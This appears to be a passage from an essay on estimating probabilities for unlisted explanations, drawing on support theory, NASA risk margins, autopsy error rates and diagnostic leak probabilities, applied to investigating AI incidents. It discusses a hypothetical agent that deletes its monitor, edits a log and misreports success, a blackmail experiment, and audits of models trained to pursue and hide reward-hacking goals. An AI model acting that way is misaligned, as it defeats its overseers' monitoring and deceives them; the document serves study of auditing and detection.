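s(not A) = w × [s(B) + s(C) + s(D)], where w is between 0 and 1

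Suppose an investigator of the deleted monitoring code considers four explanations and gives each a support of 2. If the investigator lists all four, each gets a probability of 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. Now suppose a manager asks only whether the agent had a concealed aim, and that w, the weight given to the support for unlisted explanations, is 0.5. The other three explanations have a combined support of 6, but it is counted as 3, so the answer is 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 40%. If the manager asked about each explanation separately, each answer would be 40%, and the four would total 160%.

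Koehler and colleagues then asked what determines w. They had 115 Stanford students and staff estimate the probability of each of four majors (economics, political science, psychology and sociology) for a student, given one course the student had taken. The four majors were the only possibilities. Only 7 of the 115 gave answers that totalled 100% or less. The totals were higher for courses that fit all four majors well, such as statistics, than for courses that fit none of them well, such as modern physics.

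Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well cancels out of Bayes' rule, so it should not change any explanation's probability. In these experiments, it raised the probability people gave to whichever explanation they were judging. Koehler and colleagues propose that w falls as the evidence for that explanation gets stronger, because people with a good explanation in front of them spend less effort on the alternatives. In the example above, if new evidence doubled the support for all four explanations and w fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the answer to the manager's question would rise from 40% to 4 ÷ (4 + 3) = 57%.

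One of their experiments used crime stories and asked how likely each suspect was to be guilty, which is close to what an AI investigator does. A long transcript in which an agent deletes its monitor, edits a log and reports success may fit confusion and scheming equally well. People who read it with one of these explanations in mind may still become more confident in that explanation.

The effect appears in auditors as well as in students and doctors. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), an accounting counterpart to *Support Theory*, experienced staff of large international firms judged how likely events at a client company were. When the researchers split one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing, its judged likelihood more than doubled.

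### When examples lower the estimate

Support theory assumes that describing a category in more detail can raise its judged probability but never lower it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found that it sometimes does lower it. They gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, each followed by a question. One described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that she hates some types of pets. Others estimated how likely it was that she hates "horses or some other types of pets", which means the same thing.

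Across the questions, the plain version got an average estimate of 56.2. Adding an unlikely example, such as horses, reduced it to 44.6. Adding a likely example, such as tarantulas, left it about the same at 57.3, so, contrary to support theory, naming typical cases did not raise the estimate. A proposed explanation is that people interpret a category as its typical members. "Pets she hates" already suggests tarantulas, so mentioning them adds nothing, while mentioning horses makes the whole category seem less plausible.

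This conflicts less with the medical results than it seems to, because Redelmeier's doctors gave each diagnosis its own probability, and the sum went up, while Sarah's judges gave one probability to a whole category with an example attached. An investigator who ends a list with "other causes, such as a cosmic ray corrupting the computer's memory" may give that line a lower probability than "other causes" alone, so any possibility worth mentioning should have its own line.

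### Equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest instead that people typically start by giving every entry on the list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The final probabilities therefore depend on how many entries the list has, whatever those entries contain.

Some of the figures above fit this surprisingly well. The short list for the actress had three entries, so an equal share would be 33%, and the doctors gave gastroenteritis 31%. The long list had six, so an equal share would be 17%, and they gave it 16%. In the car experiment, pruning the tree cut the number of entries from seven to four, which would raise an equal share for "all other problems" from 14% to 25%. The students' actual figures were lower but rose in a similar proportion. The figures for ectopic pregnancy fit less well, and a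 few matches can't settle the question. Equal shares and support may both affect the estimates. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model that combines them, aiming for estimates that depend less on how the possibilities were divided.

The two accounts differ on how much a longer list helps. If support theory is right, naming a cause brings out evidence that people had neglected, so the new estimates should usually be more accurate. If people instead start by dividing probability equally among the listed causes, they will give some to any cause that is added, even an implausible one.

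This gives whoever writes the list a good deal of power over the finding. The list for the deleted monitoring code had six candidates, one of which was a concealed aim. Adding a residual line makes seven entries, so an equal share for the concealed aim is 14%. Someone could merge the other five candidates into "an error of some kind" and split the concealed aim into "escape monitoring", "hide earlier mistakes" and "get access to more files". The three sinister entries would then make up 60% of a five-entry list before anyone had looked at the evidence. Readers would adjust those shares in light of the evidence, but probably not far enough. Merging the sinister explanations and splitting the innocent ones would have the opposite effect, and a company embarrassed by its agent has a reason to do it.

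### Comparing explanations at the same level of detail

Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to eliminate the effect. They advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities that are about equally specific, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with everything else. They also suggest listing the alternatives to the favoured diagnosis and then reconsidering it. It makes sense to do this before assigning probabilities, since people who have already assigned them to a short list may not adjust them enough when the list grows.

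In the AI case, "the agent deleted the monitor so that it could copy the user's files to an outside server" is a detailed story, while "some sort of mistake" is a vague category. Listing them side by side favours the story. The investigator can instead break the mistake down into equally specific accounts: the agent took the monitor for an unused file, followed a clean-up instruction in a document, or was trying to get past an error message. Alternatively, the investigator can compare two broad categories, "deliberate evasion" and "mistake". Either comparison is fair, as long as the evidence is equally good or bad for the level of detail chosen.

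This advice is risky because some explanations are more memorable than others. Slovic and colleagues describe how people generally tend to judge things as likely if examples come easily to mind. In their studies, people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. Talking about a remote danger can also make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Biologists who raised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, soon regretted it because people in the public debate forgot that the risks were hypothetical.

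A machine turning on its makers is a familiar story, so adding three versions of it to a list will probably raise its judged probability more than adding three versions of a less familiar explanation, such as an agent misreading a file path. The machine that turns on its makers should still be listed, given the harm it could do. An investigator can write the evidence from the case beside each new entry. An entry with no evidence can stay on the list because of its severity, with a low probability.

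An investigator can check how much the division of a list affects the estimates by giving two colleagues different lists, one that divides up the innocent explanations and one that divides up the sinister ones. If a concealed aim gets 15% from one list and 20% from the other, the division has little effect. If it gets 15% and 50%, the investigator should report both figures, because an average would look more precise than it is. Both lists still need a residual category for causes nobody can name, and its probability is better estimated from records of past misses, where they exist, than from intuition.

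### Judgements about AI systems

None of the studies cited here asked people or language models to judge the behaviour of an AI system. They covered car trouble, illness, college majors, crime and company accounts. The effect appeared in students, mechanics, doctors and auditors, so people who investigate AI agents probably show it too, though its size is harder to guess. Language models may well have picked it up from human writing, but we can't assume they did.

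The actress experiment would be easy to copy. Two groups of investigators could read the same transcript, one with a list of two candidates and "none of the above", and the other with the same list plus three more candidates. If the second group gave the three extra candidates and "none of the above" much more total probability than the first group gave "none of the above" alone, the effect would apply to this kind of judgement too. Researchers could also give the two lists to a language model in separate sessions.

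The answer would matter most to people who use language models to sort transcripts. A model that must label each incident "confused", "misaligned" or "other" is in the same position as the doctors with the short list. Before relying on the share of incidents marked "other", an investigator could have the model sort a sample again with several more labels and see how many incidents move out of "confused" and "misaligned".

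## Estimating the residual from past misses

NASA has used its record of past misses to set a numerical allowance for risks that its engineers don't know about or take too lightly. Hospitals have a longer record, from autopsies that revealed diseases the patients' doctors had missed. The nearest equivalent for AI is a few experiments in which researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask other people to find it.

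### The Shuttle estimates

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and on Columbia in 2003. Over those years, engineers repeatedly estimated the probability of losing the crew on a single flight. Most of the later estimates came from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the possible accidents, calculate the probability of each (often with fault trees) and combine them into a total. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2016), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collected the results:

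| Date | Estimated risk per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | The same approach with more use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house assessment, covering part of the vehicle and flight |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | A similar, unpublished analysis |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full assessments made after the Columbia accident |

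Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, then used the Shuttle's final risk model, which included everything NASA had learned from both accidents, to estimate the risk of earlier flights. The estimate for the first flight was about 1 in 12. The judgement-based estimate of 1982 was therefore between 80 and 800 times too low, and the 1983 estimate was about three times too low. Neither team had the later knowledge, so much of the difference between their errors must come from how they made their estimates.

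The hindsight figure also comes from a model. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the Shuttle would have had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. That could have been luck, or the true risk may have been a little lower.

To estimate how much of the early risk a careful analyst could have calculated at the time, Benjamin and his co-authors took the hindsight model and changed the probabilities of the two kinds of accident that destroyed Challenger and Columbia, as though neither had happened. The actual risk was about five times what this reconstruction gave just before the 25th flight, which was Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th. Nobody made a detailed assessment in 1986, so the reconstructed figure is a guess about what one would have found, made by people who already knew about both accidents.

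NASA engineers knew about the hazards that caused both accidents: the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of Challenger's booster rockets could fail in the cold, and foam from Columbia's fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. This is why Benjamin and colleagues speak of "unknown and underappreciated" risks. The fivefold gap does not measure the residual as defined here, because most of it comes from causes that would have been on the list with too low a probability. An investigator of an AI incident who borrows the figure is correcting for underestimated causes as well as missing ones.

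### How the risk came down

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and then fell in steps when an accident exposed a cause and NASA dealt with it. The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. Between the two accidents, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris then began to hit the orbiter, which raised the total risk by about 80%.

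Benjamin and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the same history, with the total risk halving about every 40 flights. They found the same rate of decline for three families of rockets. The curve is useful for planning a programme, but an engineer who used it after flight 24 would have thought the Shuttle much safer than it was, because the uneventful flights had taught NASA little about the O-rings.

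Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, point out that O-ring and foam problems had appeared on flights before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but NASA's procedures failed to reveal what those problems implied. They recommend writing down in advance how a system normally behaves, then investigating every departure from that description, including those that came nowhere near causing an accident. This seems a good rule for AI agents too. A transcript in which an agent does something harmless and inexplicable may be the easiest evidence of an unlisted cause for a company to get.

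Youngblood and Dezfuli doubt that better procedures for listing failures could remove the early risk of a new system. If this were easy, they argue, somebody would have done it by now. They also reject the common idea that a calculated risk describes what the system will achieve once it matures, and treat it as roughly the best case. The system would reach that level only if engineers removed every unknown fault without creating new ones, which NASA failed to do with the foam.

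### Rockets and reactors

Two accidents are weak evidence for a general rule, so Benjamin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in rocket launches, which have failed often enough to give useful statistics. Among the first five launches of each of 15 rocket families that began flying between 1957 and 1999, 21 of 75 failed (28%). Across all launches of the 19 families they examined, about 7% failed.

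Most of these rockets had no risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the risk from unknown causes from the way failures declined. They measured a rocket's initial failure rate by counting how many launches it took to reach ten failures. The American Atlas reached ten in 19 launches, a rate of 53%. They then judged how much of the decline came from removing unknown causes and how much from general improvement. For Atlas, the total initial risk was about three times the risk from known causes. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed hurriedly during the Cold War, it was about ten times. For Delta the two were almost equal, because its designers had started from Thor, an older rocket that had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other methods give very different initial failure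 rates from the same data.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of its kind, estimated the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial nuclear reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a rate of 1 in 5,000, four times the prediction. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction.

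Three accidents are too few to give a precise ratio. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be anywhere from slightly below the predicted rate to about 12 times it. The study was also about American reactors, and only one of the accidents happened in the United States. Operators at Three Mile Island had inadequate instruments, which the study had not considered. Those at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time left out. Only Fukushima had a cause that Benjamin and colleagues count as known, and they concede that some people would call it underappreciated. On their count, known causes produced one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction, and the other two accidents came from causes the analysts had left out.

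### Margin ratios

Benjamin and colleagues derived a table of margin ratios from these records. The margin ratio is the allowance for unknown and underrated risks divided by the calculated risk from known causes. If the total risk is five times the calculated risk, as it was for the Shuttle before flight 25, the ratio is 4. The last column below is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, which is the share of the total risk that the calculation missed.

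| Margin ratio | Conditions | Based on | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or cycles of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights | 0% |
| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, safety ranked above cost and schedule, inclusive management, familiar technology | Delta's first 75 flights | 50% |
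| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule ranked at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | Atlas's first 75 flights | 67% |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ranked first and inclusive management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, had the post-Columbia improvements been in place | 67% |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule ranked at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights | 80% |
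| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety ranked well below cost or schedule, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Molniya/Soyuz's first 75 flights | 90% |

"New technology" here also covers familiar technology that engineers combine in new ways or scale up beyond what they understand, and parts so closely linked that a problem in one spreads to others. The published sentence about Atlas describes its row as involving such technology, but it seems to be missing a "not".

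The ratios involve a lot of judgement. The second row for a ratio of 2 describes a hypothetical Shuttle programme. In a 2014 conference version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues justified the same ratio by imagining that the Shuttle's managers had put safety first. In the later version, they instead imagined that NASA had already made the post-Columbia improvements. They present the table as a guide to typical sizes and say it applies only where the known risk comes from a full assessment. A quickly drawn-up list would need a bigger allowance.

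They use a ratio rather than a fixed amount because fixing a known problem often protects against unknown ones. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs would also have shown damage from tiny meteoroids. A narrow fix, such as a filter on an AI agent's destructive commands, does not have this effect.

### A branch for unknown causes

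Two years after the margin table, two of its three authors, Everett and Dezfuli, proposed putting the residual into the fault tree itself. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018) adds an entry for "unknown failure causes" under an "or" gate, next to the known ones. The entry can go at any level of the tree, so a poorly understood subsystem gets a large unknown branch and a familiar one a small branch.

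They do not try to estimate the unknown branch directly. An analyst first forms a belief about the system's total risk from experience with similar systems. Rockets, for example, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a new rocket is unlikely to have a failure rate below 1 in 500 whatever its fault tree implies. Subtraction then gives the unknown part. If T is the total risk, K the risk from known causes and U the risk from unknown causes, and the two kinds of cause are independent, then:

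T = K + U − K × U

U = (T − K) ÷ (1 − K)

With T = 0.3 and K = 0.1, U is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. This is slightly more than T − K, which is 0.2, because the two kinds of cause sometimes overlap.

This subtraction transfers to AI better than the margin ratio does, because an investigator can measure the total by running the same scenario many times. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate was 86%, and it fell to 18% when researchers removed one instruction. The 18% is the branch for every cause except the instruction. If an "or" gate joins that branch to the instruction, the instruction alone would produce blackmail in (0.86 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 83% of runs. The calculation fails if the instruction works by strengthening some other cause, since the causes are then no longer alternatives.

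### The completeness factor

An engineer with a new rocket can't run it a thousand times, so the belief about total risk has to come from somewhere else. Everett and Dezfuli treat the calculated risk as evidence about the total. For this they need a completeness factor, the fraction of the total risk that the analysis has found:

C = K ÷ T

With the figures above, C is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third. For small risks, C is roughly one divided by one plus the margin ratio, so completeness is about 0.33 for a ratio of 2 and 0.2 for a ratio of 4. Nobody knows C exactly, so they give it a range with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In the slides for their talk, Everett and Dezfuli describe this as roughly right for a programme like the Shuttle. The average looks a little high, as the gap before flight 25 implies 0.2.

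In the example, the analyst initially believes that the total risk is about 0.3, and the fault tree then gives 0.1. With a completeness of 0.3, a calculated risk of 0.1 corresponds to a total of about 0.33, and the updated belief is 0.32. Taking the fault tree at face value would instead have lowered the belief sharply. If managers had decided to accept any risk below, say, 0.2, they would have gone ahead based on the fault tree alone.

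The answer depends almost entirely on the two beliefs that the analyst supplies. If the calculated risk is 0.1, a completeness of 0.5 implies a total risk of 0.2, and a completeness of 0.2 implies a total of 0.5. The method requires the analyst to state a value for completeness, which a conventional fault tree implicitly assumes is 1. But the method doesn't supply that value, which has to come from a record like the Shuttle's.

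### Are known and unknown causes independent?

The word "independent" covers two assumptions here. One is that an unknown fault is no more likely to appear when a known one does. Everett and Dezfuli assume this because engineers have studied the known faults closely, so anything they missed is probably unrelated. With T = 0.3 and K = 0.1, the assumption makes only a moderate difference. U would be 0.2 if the two kinds of fault never occurred together, and 0.3 if an unknown fault accompanied every known one. Independence gives 0.22, near the bottom of that range.

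The other assumption is about whether an analyst who learns that the known risk is higher than they thought should also raise the estimate for unknown causes. Everett and Dezfuli see arguments both ways. Unknown faults may have nothing to do with known ones, but a badly run safety programme would make both worse. In their example they assume full correlation, meaning that the two estimates always rise and fall together, because this makes the mathematics much simpler. The unknown risk then has an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If the two estimates were independent, the average would hardly change but the standard deviation would be about 0.10. Assuming full correlation therefore makes the estimate of unknown risk look more certain than assuming independence would.

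In AI investigations, a team that misjudges the candidates on its list because it has little time or has seen few similar cases has probably also left some off. If later tests show that the team's first ranking was badly wrong, it has reason to raise the residual as well as reorder the list.

### What autopsies find

Engineers usually learn about an unlisted cause only after an accident. Doctors can check their diagnoses more often, because an autopsy can show what the patient had. Shojania, Burton and colleagues (2003) reviewed 53 sets of autopsies in *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*. They called an error "major" if doctors had missed the main underlying disease or the main cause of death, and "class I" if a correct diagnosis might also have changed the patient's chance of survival. The median rates were 23.5% of autopsies for major errors and 9% for class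 I errors.

These error rates don't apply to all patients who die, because hospitals autopsy only a small proportion of bodies and doctors are more likely to ask for an autopsy when a death puzzles them. To adjust for this, Shojania and colleagues compared studies with high and low autopsy rates. They estimated that a modern American hospital that autopsied 5% of its dead, about the national average, would find major errors in 24.4% of those autopsies, while one that autopsied everyone would find them in 8.4%. The selection of bodies can therefore nearly triple the apparent rate. For class I errors, the figures were 6.7% and 4.1%. Major errors had also become less common, by about a fifth every ten years.

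Later reviews of particular groups give similar results. *Diagnostic errors in the intensive care unit* (Winters, Custer and colleagues, 2012) combined 31 studies covering 5,863 autopsies of adults who had died in intensive care. The autopsies found at least one missed diagnosis in 28% of these patients and a potentially fatal one in 8%. Intensive care patients are very ill and often have several diseases at once, but they are also monitored more closely and tested more often than other patients.

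An autopsy can show that the final diagnosis was wrong, but not whether the right one was on the doctor's list. The doctor may have considered a blood clot in the lung, for example, and dismissed it. So the autopsy figures, like the Shuttle gap, combine unlisted causes with underrated ones, and they set an upper limit on how often the right diagnosis was missing from the list. They also omit patients who recovered despite a wrong diagnosis or are still alive with one.

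The selection effect would also apply to AI incidents, since companies investigate the behaviour that alarms or puzzles them. A miss rate from those cases would be too high for AI failures in general, but it might be about right for the next alarming case, which will reach investigators the same way. Similarly, when using the autopsy record, 8% is the better starting point for a patient whose illness makes sense to the doctors, and 24% may be closer for one whose illness puzzles them.

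### Audits with a planted goal

For AI systems, researchers can create cases with known answers. They train a model to have a particular goal, hide the goal from auditors, and see whether the auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's goal was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers had the model read invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It then exploited others that it had only read about, so it had acquired something close to a goal in the sense used here. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this.

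Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done, and three of them found the goal. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, as an outside customer would.

One failure in four is a miss rate of 25%, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the experiment covers only one planted goal. The difference in access may be more useful than the rate, because an outside investigator with only a chat window should probably allow for a larger residual than a company examining its own model.

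Language models have so far done worse as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same problem to an agent built on its Claude model. A single investigation found the planted goal 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many separate investigations raised this to 42%, which is still a miss rate of 58%. Newer models may well do better.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing more broadly, on 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and do not admit to it when asked. An auditing agent's success in finding the behaviour varied greatly with how the researchers had planted it. Behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to find than those learned from example conversations, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still. Some tools that gave good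 evidence when tested alone did not help the agent. If the miss rate changes this much with the training method, no single rate can describe auditing in general.

### Are planted goals easier to find than natural ones?

Planted goals are probably easier to find than goals that emerge from ordinary training. Auditors looking for a planted goal know there is something to find, whereas a company investigating an odd incident does not. A planted goal usually comes from a short burst of training on material about one subject, which leaves traces in the training data and perhaps in the model. Because someone chose the goal, it can be stated in a sentence and is the kind of goal people think of planting. A goal that emerged from ordinary training might be a vague mixture that no auditor would put into words, and a search for something like "secretly loyal to a country" would miss it.

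Natural goals may instead be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers train many of their test models to conceal what they have learned, while ordinary training may not teach a model to hide anything. A planted habit may also appear only in response to a few unusual requests, whereas a natural goal should influence behaviour in many situations, so users would come across it by accident. It is hard to say whether natural goals are easier or harder to find overall, because nobody has a collection of them to compare with the planted ones. The safest reading of a known-answer test is that an auditing method that often misses planted goals deserves little trust with natural ones, while success with planted goals is only mildly reassuring.

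Researchers also need to record false alarms separately. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and a method detects 75% of those goals but also reports a hidden goal in 20% of ordinary models. Out of 1,000 models, the method would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag 180, so only 29% of its alarms would be right. To measure the false-alarm rate, researchers must include some models with nothing planted in them and not tell the auditors which ones they are. Otherwise a method could score well by reporting a hidden goal in every model.

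### Whether the records transfer

NASA's ratio describes how often a type of system fails, but an investigator of an AI agent wants to know whether one system's goal is missing from a list. The share-missed column in the margin table partly connects the two questions. If a new rocket resembles the early Shuttle and fails, the chance that analysts had missed or underrated the cause is about 80%. Someone could argue that AI systems belong in the same row, because AI companies work with new technology under heavy time pressure, and that the residual should therefore start at 80%.

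That goes much too far, because the 80% includes underrated causes, which made up nearly all of it for the Shuttle. It also describes causes of failure, which may have nothing to do with goals. The agent that misread an instruction, for example, did not need an unusual goal to fail. The figure comes from rockets and spacecraft, where analysts spent months or years listing possible causes. We have no evidence that the proportion is similar when a few people spend a week on a transcript.

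Findings about an AI system's natural goals lack the independent checks available in other cases. Accident boards used physical evidence to trace the Shuttle losses to the O-rings and the foam. Pathologists can open the body, and researchers who planted a goal know what they planted. In the published investigations of alarming AI behaviour described earlier, the investigators judged the cause by the same kinds of test they had used to find it. If they were wrong in some of those cases, nobody has counted them as misses. An AI company could record each finding, a prediction based on it about the system's later behaviour, and whether the prediction came true. Such a record would take years to build, and it would show only that a finding had failed, not what the true goal was.

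In the meantime an investigator can try several values for the residual. Youngblood and Dezfuli describe a version of this for engineers who can't justify any single prior, in which the analyst updates each of a set of reasonable priors with the evidence and checks whether they all lead to the same decision. Suppose an investigator divides the probability among six named explanations for the deleted monitoring code and gives a concealed aim 20%, before setting aside any residual. A residual of 10% reduces that to 18%, a residual of 25% to 15%, and a residual of 50% to 10%. If the company would restrict the agent at any probability above 5%, all three residuals lead to the same decision. If it would do so only above 15%, the decision depends on the choice of residual, and the investigator should state this in the report.

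### NASA and Artemis II

In March 2026 NASA was preparing Artemis II, which would take four astronauts around the Moon on the Space Launch System, a rocket that had flown only once. NASA's safety advisers had warned as early as 2014, in a report that Benjamin and colleagues quote, that the actual risk of the rocket's early flights could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, and they asked for a healthy margin between the two.

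After the flight readiness review, reporters asked for a figure for the risk of Artemis II. Lori Glaze, the official in charge of the programme, replied that she "wouldn't actually put a number on it", according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (2026). John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets had succeeded about half the time on their first flights, and that a programme that flies regularly might expect one failure in 50 by its second or third launch. Artemis II came about three and a half years after the first flight, so he placed its risk somewhere between the two. He also said NASA was avoiding probabilities because it had so little data. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are 'go' for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* quotes him as thinking the mission was in a "much better position" than one in two.

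Even the comparison with past rockets depends on which ones are included. In the data Benjamin and colleagues used, 5 of 19 new rockets (26%, not half) failed on their first launch. Honeycutt may have had a different group in mind or a stricter definition of success.

NASA's inspector general had just published a report on the programme's Moon landers, which listed crew-loss risks of 1 in 30 for a whole landing mission and 1 in 40 for the part at the Moon. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* calls these figures thresholds, meaning the most risk that NASA is prepared to accept, though some coverage presented them as estimates of the danger. A threshold applies to the total risk, including the margin, so with a ratio of 4 the calculated risk would have to be 1 in 150 or lower before the total could be expected to meet a threshold of 1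 in 30. The inspector general also noted that the Shuttle's managers had believed they were working to a limit of 1 in 100 when the actual risk on early flights was 1 in 10.

Chunks of the heat shield broke off the Orion capsule when it returned from the first Artemis flight, and the capsule for Artemis II already had a similar shield. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026) describes how NASA delayed the mission, spent more than a year looking for the cause, and then asked an independent team to check the explanation. Paul Sean Hill, a former director of mission operations who led the team, had expected to reject the explanation but was persuaded by it. This is close to what Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend, but NASA was investigating a known anomaly that the first flight had survived.

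Artemis II launched on April 1. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports astronaut Victor Glover's account of a warning that came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn and could have changed the mission if it had come five minutes later. The flight went ahead, but one success does little to settle how likely failure was. A rocket with a 1-in-50 chance of failure would succeed 98% of the time, and one with a 1-in-5 chance would still succeed 80% of the time.

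## Working out what the residual predicts

Records of past misses help an investigator choose the residual's prior but not its likelihood. To find the likelihood, doctors estimate how often a symptom appears in people who have no disease on the list, and they follow up with patients who go home without a diagnosis.

### The leak probability

Since the 1980s, researchers have built diagnostic programs as networks in which arrows run from diseases to findings (symptoms, signs and test results), and each arrow has a probability. No network includes every disease. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) describes the usual remedy, an extra cause called a leak that stands for everything the network leaves out. The leak is always present in the network, so a patient with none of the listed diseases can still have the finding.

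Most of these networks combine the causes with a formula called a noisy-OR. It works like the "or" gate in a fault tree, except that each cause produces the effect only some of the time. The finding is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each of the patient's listed diseases would produce the finding by itself. Suppose a disease causes fever with probability 0.8 and the leak is 0.05. A patient with the disease has a fever with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.2) = 0.81, and a patient with no listed disease has one with probability 0.05.

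A leak of zero would make any fever proof of a listed disease. If the list has only one disease, which 1% of patients have and which causes fever with probability 0.8, a fever raises the probability of that disease to 14% with a leak of 0.05 and to 45% with a leak of 0.01. The probability that the disease causes fever matters much less, since raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would only change the 14% to 15%.

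Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, which dates from the 1980s, points out that combining the probabilities can count the leak twice. If 80% of patients with a disease have a fever, some of them would have had one anyway, so the 0.8 already includes the leak. The disease's own contribution is (0.8 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.79. The correction hardly matters when the leak is small. But if the leak is 0.3 and the effect occurs half the time when either of two causes is present alone, its probability when both are present is 0.83 without the correction and 0.64 with it. The same subtraction gave the 83% for the instruction in the blackmail experiment.

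Henrion's own example came from a plant pathologist who advised apple growers. Three causes could make a tree grow late in the season, and the pathologist had estimated the probability of late growth for all eight combinations. The formula needed only four numbers, one for each cause and a base rate of 0.1 for everything else. Two of the causes, each acting alone, gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. For both together, the formula gives 0.91, and the pathologist had estimated 0.9.

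The orchard also shows when a small probability needs careful estimation. Weather records made it 95% probable that cold had damaged trees in the region, but nobody had reported any damage. The pathologist thought the chance of no reports, if there had been damage, was only 0.025, which cut the probability of damage to 33%. If he had said 0.1, it would have been 67%. A small change has such a large effect only when two pieces of evidence conflict. People investigating an AI will often face such a conflict, because a model that has behaved well for months has now done something alarming.

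### Setting 4,040 leaks

*Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes QMR-DT, a network for general medicine that linked 534 diseases to 4,040 findings. The doctors who had compiled the underlying knowledge base thought they would need about 750 diseases to cover the important problems, so by that estimate more than 200 were still missing. Without leaks, a single false-positive blood test could have given the correct diagnosis a probability of zero, because that disease does not affect the test.

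Each finding therefore got its own leak. The knowledge base already rated findings from 1 to 5 by how badly they needed explaining. A 1 was common in healthy people, and a 5 had to be accounted for by the final diagnosis. One of the team took 44 findings and judged how often, when each one appeared, an important disease was responsible. The team fitted a line to these judgements, used it to convert every rating into a share, q, and calculated:

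Leak = chance that a listed disease produces the finding × (1 − q) ÷ q

If listed diseases give 3% of patients a certain rash and account for three quarters of all such rashes, the leak is 0.03 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1%. The largest leak in QMR-DT was 15.3%, for a fast heartbeat, which many things can cause. The smallest was about 6 in 100 million, for findings such as a blood culture that grows the tularaemia bacterium.

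These leaks were rough, since the fitted line explained only 41% of the variation in the judgements it came from. The conversion also assumed that the knowledge base contained all 750 diseases, so the leaks allowed for false alarms and minor complaints but not for the 200 or so important diseases that were missing. Those missing diseases are the part of the residual that a doctor would worry about most.

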